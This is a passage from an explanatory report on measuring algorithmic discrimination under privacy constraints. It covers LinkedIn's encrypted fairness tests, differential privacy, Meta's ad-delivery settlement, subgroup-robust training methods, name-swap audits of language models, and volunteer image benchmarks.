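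LinkedIn uses a related technique called homomorphic encryption, which lets someone add encrypted numbers, or multiply them by known ones, without decrypting them. Only about 6% of its US members have stated their race in a voluntary survey, so the company uses probabilities from BISG for the rest. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how two teams at the company measure a gap between groups. The responsible AI team holds the probabilities, and the product team holds the test results, such as whether a model wrongly flagged each member.

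1. Both teams encrypt the member IDs, each with its own key. An ID that both have encrypted looks the same whichever team went first, so they can match rows without reading the IDs. They then delete the IDs.
2. The product team encrypts its test results and hands them over.
3. For each racial group, the responsible AI team multiplies every encrypted result by that member's probability of belonging to the group and adds up the products. It also adds up the probabilities.
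4. It multiplies both sums by the same secret random number and sends them back.
5. The product team decrypts the two sums and divides one by the other. The random number cancels out.

For example, suppose the model wrongly flagged one member with a 0.8 probability of belonging to the group and correctly left another alone who had a 0.3 probability. The sums are 0.8 and 1.1, so the group's error rate is 0.8/1.1, or 73%. If the random number is 7, the product team sees only 5.6 and 7.7, which give the same rate.

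This is the weighted estimate in encrypted form. On artificial data with known answers, the encrypted calculation came within 0.0003 of the truth, so encryption barely reduces accuracy. However, testing and debugging the software took at least ten times as much engineering effort as for a comparable program that one team runs alone.

### What noise does to a small group

Encryption protects the data during the calculation, but anyone who sees enough results can still subtract one from another. Differential privacy counters this with calibrated noise. It also measures the protection. If x and x′ are two datasets that differ in one person's record, then for any set S of possible results the procedure M must satisfy

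$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S]$$

With ε = 1, including one person's data can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 4.5, the factor is 90. A smaller ε gives more protection but requires more noise.

How much the noise reduces accuracy depends on who adds it. Suppose an audit covers 10,000 people, 100 of them in a small group. The system approves 40% of the small group and 60% of everyone else.

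If people trust a custodian to see the exact data, the custodian can add noise to the totals. To reach ε = 1, it shifts the small group's 40 approvals and 60 refusals by random amounts, typically one or two people, which moves the approval rate by about one point. Each additional report on the same people weakens their protection. If the auditor wants ten such reports within the same limit, each can use only a tenth of ε, and the noise in each grows tenfold.

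If people trust nobody, each label has to change before it leaves its owner. LinkedIn treats its survey answers this way before they enter the calculation. With six racial categories, it keeps a member's true answer with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+5}$$

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other five at random. Its setting of ε = 4.5 keeps 94.7% of answers and moves about 1.05% into each wrong category. In the example, 95 of the 100 members keep their label, but so many people belong to other groups that 1.05% of them comes to 104. Most people with the small group's label are now outsiders. The approval rate among them is 50.5%, and half of the 20-point gap has disappeared.

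An auditor who knows the replacement probabilities can correct the average error, just as with a classifier whose error rates are known. The correction can't undo the chance part of the noise, and the margin of error stays wide:

| | Margin on the rate of the small group (100 people) | Margin on the rate of the other 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 9.6 points | 1.0 point |
| Noise on totals, one report, ε = 1 | 9.8 points | 1.0 point |
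| Noise on totals, ten reports, ε = 0.1 each | 22 points | 1.0 point |
| Noise on each person's label, ε = 4.5 | 15 points | 1.0 point |

Adding noise to individual labels at a loose privacy setting does more damage than adding noise to totals at a strict one. Noise on individual labels also protects some groups more than others. Someone with the small group's label has only a 48% chance of belonging to it, while the label of a group that makes up 60% of the population is right more than 99% of the time. Members of small groups are therefore protected most, but an auditor learns the least about how the system treats them.

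### What LinkedIn found

LinkedIn now uses its system to test the AI that ranks members and recommends items to them. In the top six ranks of a system that ranks members, Osoba and colleagues found no significant signs that Black, Hispanic and Native American members appeared below others who were less relevant. In a system that recommends items, they found no significant difference in the quality of recommendations between six racial groups.

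These findings are weaker than they sound. The weighted estimate often understates a gap, especially when many members' probabilities are spread over several groups. The confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for errors in the probabilities. LinkedIn also reports a disparity only if two groups' intervals do not overlap. With 96% intervals and groups of similar size, the gap must be about one and a half times as large as an ordinary 5% test would require. A strict rule makes sense for six groups, because they form 15 pairs and each could produce a false alarm, but it makes real gaps easier to miss.

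In the recommendation test, every group's score also fell below 80% of the score for the system's full test population, which can't happen if the people included resemble everyone else. Osoba and colleagues suspect this happened because they left out members outside the US and residents of some states with their own privacy laws. The comparison between groups may still hold for the people included, but it is little evidence about the rest.

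### Labels that stay on the phone

Federated statistics leave the labels on people's own devices. Each phone holds its owner's group and a record of whether the system worked for that person. It adds noise and sends an encrypted contribution, and the company can read only the sum over many phones. Apple has described such a system for IDs in Wallet, a feature that stores a driving licence on a phone, to compare how well identity verification works for different groups. Users choose whether to contribute. People need to trust the company less with this design than with the others, since no central file of labels exists. But an outsider has no data to recheck, and those who agree to take part may differ from those who don't. Apple does not appear to have published success rates by group.

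### Meta and its reviewer

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms for delivering housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Under a settlement approved the same month, Meta stopped using one of its targeting tools for housing ads and built the Variance Reduction System, according to the department's summary of the case. Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads.

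The system counts an ad's impressions (each time a user sees it) and compares the audience with the users the advertiser could have reached. Suppose men and women in that wider pool each receive half of all ads, but 40% of a housing ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is half the sum of the two differences, or 10%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to reduce the variance.

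Meta takes gender from users' profiles. It estimates race with BISG and assigns users to the most likely group if the probability exceeds 50%, so it uses thresholded labels. It adds noise to the count for each group, and the program that adjusts the bids receives only the noisy figures. The settlement sets targets for the share of ads that must stay within a variance of 5% or 10%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives results for May to August 2024. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, they were:

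| | Required share of ads | Achieved share of ads |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse is a consultancy that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months Meta sends it totals for each housing ad. Guidehouse's calculations from these totals matched Meta's exactly, so Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but the totals themselves could still be wrong. Guidehouse also created artificial data to test how Meta samples users, estimates race and adds noise.

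Noise can make compliance look better than it is. It pushes some ads' measurements over a limit and others under it, so if more ads sit just above the limit than just below, more will appear to move into compliance than out of it. Guidehouse checked for this and found more ads just below the limits than just above, so the noise had not made Meta's results look better in that period.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested Meta's mitigation system without the company's cooperation by running the same ads with and without the system. Meta reports where an ad's viewers live but not their race, so the researchers took race labels from North Carolina's voter file and built audiences with Black voters from some regions and white voters from others. They could then infer viewers' race from their region. The system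 reduced variance, but the ads reached fewer people and cost advertisers more per person reached.

They also criticised the settlement itself. It counts impressions instead of people, so Meta could meet a target by showing an ad to the same few users repeatedly. Meta could also meet its targets by showing the ad less often to the better-served group, which would help nobody and could leave fewer people aware of a flat to rent.

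Court oversight of the settlement ran until 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The end of that oversight removes the main outside pressure on Meta to keep publishing such figures.

### Did anyone agree to this?

In most of these cases, nobody asked the people concerned for consent. Airbnb's guests did not choose the race that someone assigned them from their photos, and the Dutch students could not keep their data out of the totals. LinkedIn lets members opt out of having their data used in these tests. The system's designers say that it never puts anyone in a racial category, and that it calculates probabilities for each test and deletes them afterwards. This answers the fear of misuse better than the objection about consent, since members who have never heard of the system can hardly opt out of it.

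Asking everyone for consent would bring back the problem of missing answers. LinkedIn tried using only the 6% of members who had answered its survey, with a statistical correction for how they differed from other members. The corrected figures gave the right direction of the bias but not a reliable estimate of its size. A company may therefore measure the gap badly if it uses only willing participants, but it has to justify including everybody. The case for including everybody is strongest for a public body that can impose fines, as DUO did, and weaker for a platform that people can leave.

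Encrypting group labels also protects users less when the labels are estimates. Imana and colleagues point out that BISG is a public formula, so anyone with a user's surname and ZIP code can work out the same probabilities. They question why Meta adds noise to hide the results, especially since the noise makes outside checks harder. A platform could blame any discrepancy on it. Encryption is more useful for survey answers and official records, which an outsider can't reconstruct.

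### Categories and small groups

LinkedIn's six racial categories come from a 1997 federal standard, which has no category for people of Middle Eastern descent. A 2024 revision adds one, and federal agencies have until March 2029 to adopt it. Osoba and colleagues concede that the categories are contested but argue that a shared standard makes results easy to understand. They doubt that the method would transfer to Europe, where the groups at risk of discrimination differ from one country to the next.

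The Dutch categories have similar problems. A student whose grandparents came from Morocco but whose parents were born in the Netherlands counts as Dutch, although an official might well see that student as Moroccan. If officials had singled out such students too, the totals would have understated the disparity, because the register labels are based on birthplace and not on how officials saw the students.

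Small groups fare worst under all these designs, and the usual remedy is to merge them. LinkedIn combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group for its ranking test, because the test compares neighbours in a list and needs enough pairs of each kind. The merged test can detect smaller gaps, but it would miss the problem if the system ranked Hispanic members too high and Native American members too low by amounts that cancelled out. Meta puts everybody who is not Black, Hispanic or white into a single category, and omits some impressions when an ad's audience is too small for the noise to work properly. Guidehouse replied that these omissions were too few to affect compliance, which is true of the overall percentages but does not help a group that the system leaves out.

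### Taking the company's word

Separating LinkedIn's two teams stops a curious engineer from seeing members' race beside their results, but both teams work for LinkedIn, which could still decide to combine the files. All of Osoba's co-authors worked at LinkedIn when they built the system, and nobody outside the company has published a check of its findings. The co-authors say that each team creates its own keys, holds them only in memory and destroys them after each test, and that new measurements need legal approval. These controls guard against misuse of the labels, but an outsider cannot tell from them whether the company chose revealing tests or published all the results.

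Outside reviewers can help only if they have enough access. Imana and colleagues write that Meta did not share its ε with the reviewer, but Guidehouse's report refers to a January 2023 agreement that defines the noise settings. Meta's public descriptions omit the value, so other researchers can't calculate how much of a difference the noise could explain. Imana and colleagues recommend that future settlements require someone to certify that the company has applied the noise correctly, and that reviewers run their own test ads.

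This objection applies least to the Dutch audit. DUO supplied the records of whom it had scored and visited, so the result still depends partly on DUO having reported them accurately. But Statistics Netherlands added the data on origins, published its totals within weeks, and had no reason to protect DUO. Algorithm Audit also put its code online, so anyone can recalculate the 6.2 figure.

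## Can a system be tested without knowing any real user's group?

The methods described so far all need someone to state, guess or store real users' groups. Without this information, an auditor can still calculate how badly any group could be faring, test the system on pairs of cases that differ only in a name, or test it on volunteers who have stated their group.

### The worst case for any group

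Suppose that a system made 500 errors on 10,000 people and that nobody recorded anyone's group. A group of 1,000 might contain none of the errors or all of them, so its error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. In general, if a share e of all people suffered an error and a group makes up a share α of them, the group's error rate is at most e/α, or 100% if e/α is more than 1. With an overall error rate of 5%, the limits are:

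| Group's share of all people | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% or less | 100% |

An auditor can also set the highest acceptable error rate and look up the smallest group size at which the system stays within it. If the limit is 20%, the system meets it for every group that makes up at least a quarter of the people, whoever its members are. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) call this smallest size a certificate of robustness in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*.

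The calculation is useful only when errors are rare and the group is large. An auditor can learn almost nothing from it about approval rates, because the bank in the loan example could have refused everyone in group B. The auditor also needs outcome labels to count errors.

Li and colleagues get tighter limits by considering only groups that differ in attributes the auditor has chosen, such as age, district or the length of a text. Their method has three steps:

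1. On half of the data, train a program to predict the system's error from the chosen attributes.
2. On the other half, sort people by predicted error and average the worst share α.
3. Correct the average for mistakes in the predictions.

If Z stands for the attributes and μ(Z) for the average error among people who share them, the result is the average over the worst tail:

$$W_\alpha=E\left[\mu(Z)\mid \mu(Z)\ge q_{1-\alpha}\right]$$

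Here q is the level of μ(Z) that only a share α of people exceed. Suppose the 10,000 people live in ten districts of 1,000, with error rates from 1% to 9%. The worst group of 1,000 that the auditor can define by district is then the district with the 9% error rate, so the limit falls from 50% to 9%.

This limit holds for a real group only if its members fare no worse than other people with the same attributes, an assumption the weighted estimate also requires. A minority with 100 members in each district could have suffered all 500 errors, because no district had more than 90 errors. If the auditor has many recorded attributes, *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) shows how to put statistical limits on the gaps for a very large number of subgroups at once.

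### Training against the worst case

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to training models for services that people can leave, such as speech recognition. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a small group counts for little. Its members get worse service and some leave, which gives the next model even less data about them. In a simulation that began with two groups of equal size and equal accuracy, one group had almost disappeared after 500 rounds of retraining.

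Their remedy, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), minimises the worst average loss over every way of reweighting the data within a certain distance of the original. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is on a case. The distance depends on α, the share of the smallest group that the operator wants to protect. The problem reduces to

$$\min_{\theta,\eta}\;C\sqrt{E\left[(\ell_\theta-\eta)_+^2\right]}+\eta,\qquad C=\sqrt{2\left(\tfrac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)^2+1}$$

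where θ stands for the model's settings and η is a threshold. The operator picks a threshold and trains the model to reduce the squared excess of each loss above it. Cases below the threshold don't count at all. The operator then repeats this with other thresholds and keeps the one that gives the lowest total, which is an upper limit on the average loss of every group of at least size α.

In the simulation, DRO kept accuracy at about 80% for both groups. Hashimoto and colleagues also trained text-autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets, which an earlier project had sorted into African-American and Standard American English. They then paid 1,000 people to type assigned tweets with the systems. For the African-American English tweets, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for the other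 tweets. The typists were copying other people's tweets, though, and the researchers simulated the long-run effects from the survey answers.

DRO can't distinguish a badly served group from a set of cases with wrong outcome labels. If a bank's records list some reliable borrowers as defaulters, a good model will seem wrong about them, and DRO will give those cases the most weight. Wang and colleagues add that the worst-off "group" in a yes-or-no task may be little more than the people the model misclassified. Hashimoto and colleagues themselves call the method unsuitable for loans, admissions and criminal justice, because the group it protects may differ from the groups that have suffered discrimination.

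Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, tried to avoid chasing bad labels. Their method, ARL, trains two programs in turn. One learns the task. The other, the adversary, looks at people's inputs and outcome labels and gives more weight to the kinds of people on whom the first program makes errors:

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\sum_i\lambda_\phi(x_i,y_i)\,\ell(h_\theta(x_i),y_i)$$

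Here h is the first program's prediction, and λ is the weight that the adversary gives to a person with inputs x and outcome y. The adversary has to find a pattern in x and y, so errors scattered at random should receive little extra weight. In the experiments, the adversary was a simple linear model, because a more flexible one might learn to pick out single outliers.

Lahoti and colleagues measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and compared the group with the lowest AUC under each method:

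| Dataset | Ordinary training | DRO, tuned for overall AUC | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC (law school admission) | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

ARL's gains for the worst-off group are about a point, and on COMPAS it did slightly worse than ordinary training. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that wrong outcome labels in COMPAS are part of the reason. The adversary also has less information about race there, since a simple model could predict race from the other data for only 61% of people, compared with 90% in Adult and 94% in LSAC. Those last two figures may overstate how well the data predict race, because a program that always guesses "white" is right 90% of the time if 90% of people are white. When the researchers randomly flipped outcome labels in Adult, both DRO and ARL got worse. They did about equally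 well until a fifth of the labels were wrong, which matched the group size set for DRO, and after that DRO fell much further.

Later comparisons have mostly been discouraging. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) found that no method it tried on patient data consistently beat ordinary training. Training on each group separately, or on equal numbers from each, typically did better than DRO, but both need group labels. *Contextures* (2025) tested two forms of DRO on COMPAS, and both did worse than ordinary training even for the worst-off group. Adding wrong labels barely affected ordinary training but made DRO much worse and very unstable. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) reports that discarding outliers before reweighting improves results, but this can also discard members of a very small, badly served group, who may look like outliers.

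None of these methods measures a gap between groups. The researchers could tell whether their methods had helped anyone only because their test data recorded race and sex. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that an operator without such data would struggle to tell.

### Changing only the name

An auditor who writes the test cases can decide which group each one appears to belong to. Economists did this in a 2004 experiment that Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) describe in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, and employers called back those with white-sounding names 50% more often than those with Black-sounding names. The test needs no data about real applicants, and because the two résumés in a pair are identical except for the name, the name must have caused any consistent difference.

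In 2024, OpenAI applied the idea to ChatGPT, which could remember users' names and at the time had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. For *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took 1.1 million first messages that subscribers had sent in late 2023 and early 2024, and had six models answer them as if the user had a different name. They used 350 names associated with two genders and four racial groups, and sorted the messages into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter.

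GPT-4o then compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which name each had gone to, and judged whether the difference would amount to a harmful stereotype. A chatbot's answers vary even when the name stays the same, so some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. Suppose a user asks for project ideas, and the model suggests teaching projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman gets teaching and the man engineering, and in another quarter the reverse happens. The researchers subtracted the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotyped pairs, which gives zero here.

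On a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. By task, the rate was highest for requests to write a story, at over 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of answers by gender or race. The final models showed roughly 3 to 12 times less bias than versions from before the last stage of training, in which people or programs reward preferred answers.

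GPT-4o's judgments about gender correlated well with those of human raters (0.86), but its judgments about stereotypes of Hispanic users correlated only weakly (0.34), so the racial results are less reliable. The models in the study are now old, but OpenAI lists a test of the same kind in its 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6.

### Results on newer models

Gao and colleagues ran the résumé experiment on 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real job postings, and the model answered yes or no to a phone interview for each candidate. Only pairs with different answers affect the gap in acceptance rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The difference, 510 of 24,024 pairs, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

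None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. Most of the later models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues see a reversal between generations, probably because of changes in how companies train models to behave, but their panel includes only one model from the older generation.

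Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, got a different result when they asked models to estimate a salary. They gave five models, mostly older ones, 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés. Every model's average estimate was higher for male résumés, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But besides changing the name, title and pronouns, the researchers had added wording that people often use about men or women, such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women. Where they could separate the effects, the name, title and pronouns explained between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the added wording explained the rest.

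In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, descriptions of patients in pain. They stated the patient's race and sex or implied them with a name, then compared each answer with the one for a white man with the same case and random seed. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They could rule out a difference of more than one point on a ten-point pain scale. The evidence on opioid decisions was weaker, and in a smaller study of four models, they could not rule out a gap of about 20 percentage points.

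The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its settings.

Young and Matthews recommend that auditors first measure a noise floor, meaning how often a model changes its answer to an identical question. They cite a test in which a clinical program changed its action in 8.7% of identical reruns, and in 17.9% of reruns about controlled drugs. If changing a name altered 15% of decisions about controlled drugs, that alone would not be evidence of bias. Such instability can still hurt individuals. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that changing the name on a résumé altered how a model praised or criticised the candidate in its summary, but gave no group a consistent advantage.

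Results also depend on how the auditor signals the group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and plain labels over 14.8 million prompts. Different signals for the same group had only partly overlapping effects, and the size and even the direction of the measured bias changed with the signal. How the auditor collects the answer matters too. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage and found that none of 36 planned comparisons between names remained significant after correction. Asking a model to rank candidates instead of rating them made about as much difference as changing the name.

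A test with a short, artificial prompt can also miss bias. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which simple instructions against discrimination stopped working once the researchers added realistic context. The models then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points in interview rates. An auditor who finds no gap should therefore repeat the test with the prompts, settings and documents the deployed system uses.

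### What a name test leaves out

A paired test measures how a system responds to a signal of group membership, while an approval gap is a difference in real people's outcomes. A system can respond to the signal without producing a gap, and the reverse is also possible. Amsterdam's welfare model did not use nationality, so it would have passed a paired test that changed only nationality, yet it flagged non-Dutch applicants far more often than Dutch ones.

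The two differ because real people from different groups also differ in their addresses, work histories and ways of writing, and a paired test holds these fixed. Eloundou and colleagues mention research in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users with weaker English. Sending GPT-4 the same well-written question under the names Maria and Emily would not reveal this.

Names are also an uncertain signal. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, points out that the names auditors use vary in how strongly they suggest race and also suggest social class. A model that rejects a "Black" name may be reacting partly to the poverty it associates with that name. Using many names for each group prevents one unusual name from deciding the result, but it doesn't separate race from class if all the names for a group suggest the same class. Some groups have no distinctive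 names. Disability, for example, needs a different signal, such as an award from a disability organisation.

Paired tests are still the best way to establish that a system reacts to a group signal. An auditor needs only enough queries to run them, not outcome labels, and some methods can reduce the number of queries. But passing a paired test is weak evidence that real users get equal results.

### Volunteers who state their own group

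Changing a name does not help test systems that process faces or voices. The auditor can instead recruit volunteers, ask them to state their group, and run the system on them. Consent is also simpler under the GDPR, because volunteers have no job or benefit at stake.

Recruiting is slow and expensive, so it makes sense to do it once and share the result. Sony AI did this with the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which it released in November 2025. FHIBE contains more than 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 people from over 80 countries and areas (Sony AI, *Introducing FHIBE*). The people pictured consented, and Sony paid them, according to Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI*. The set took three years to make (Sony AI, *The FHIBE Team*, 2025), and a Japanese press release from Nature Asia describes the work as difficult and costly (*人工知能:より公平な人間画像データセットを目指して*, 2025).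 According to Sony, the lack of ethically sourced images has sometimes discouraged developers from checking for bias at all.

The researchers compared FHIBE with 27 existing image datasets. They concluded that it sets a higher standard for consent and diversity, includes more self-reported information, and can reveal more kinds of bias in existing models. Engadget reports that no existing dataset fully met Sony's standards. That result concerns how other organisations collected their images, not how any model treats people. Sony designed the standards that its own dataset meets.

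Even a sample of 2,000 people becomes small when an auditor divides it into many groups. With two groups of 1,000 and success rates near 90%, the margin of error on the gap is about 2.6 points. But 2,000 people from 81 countries average about 25 per country, and the margin on one country's success rate is then about 12 points. Adding more photographs of the same people provides less information than adding photographs of new people.

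The larger problem is that volunteers may use a system in different conditions from its real users. The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes a set meant to test for differences between people, cameras and surroundings, including lighting. Suppose a face-recognition system fails 2% of the time in good light and 10% in dim light, whatever the person's group. On a benchmark where half of each group's pictures are dim, it fails 6% of the time for both groups. But in real use, 20% of group a's attempts and 60% of group b's are in dim light, perhaps because of when people work.

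| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the benchmark | 6% | 6% |
| Share of real attempts in dim light | 20% | 60% |
| Failure rate in real use | 3.6% | 6.8% |

The benchmark shows no gap, but the real gap is 3.2 points. An auditor could correct the benchmark's estimate by weighting its results to match real conditions, but would need to know how often each group uses the system in dim light. Even if the operator's logs record the lighting, they don't record each user's group.

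Testing with volunteers suits some systems much better than others. Anyone can check whether software recognised a volunteer's face, but a test can't show whether volunteers would have repaid loans they never received. A lender could ask recruited people to submit their real finances and compare approval rates across groups, but people who sign up for paid research may not resemble people who need to borrow.
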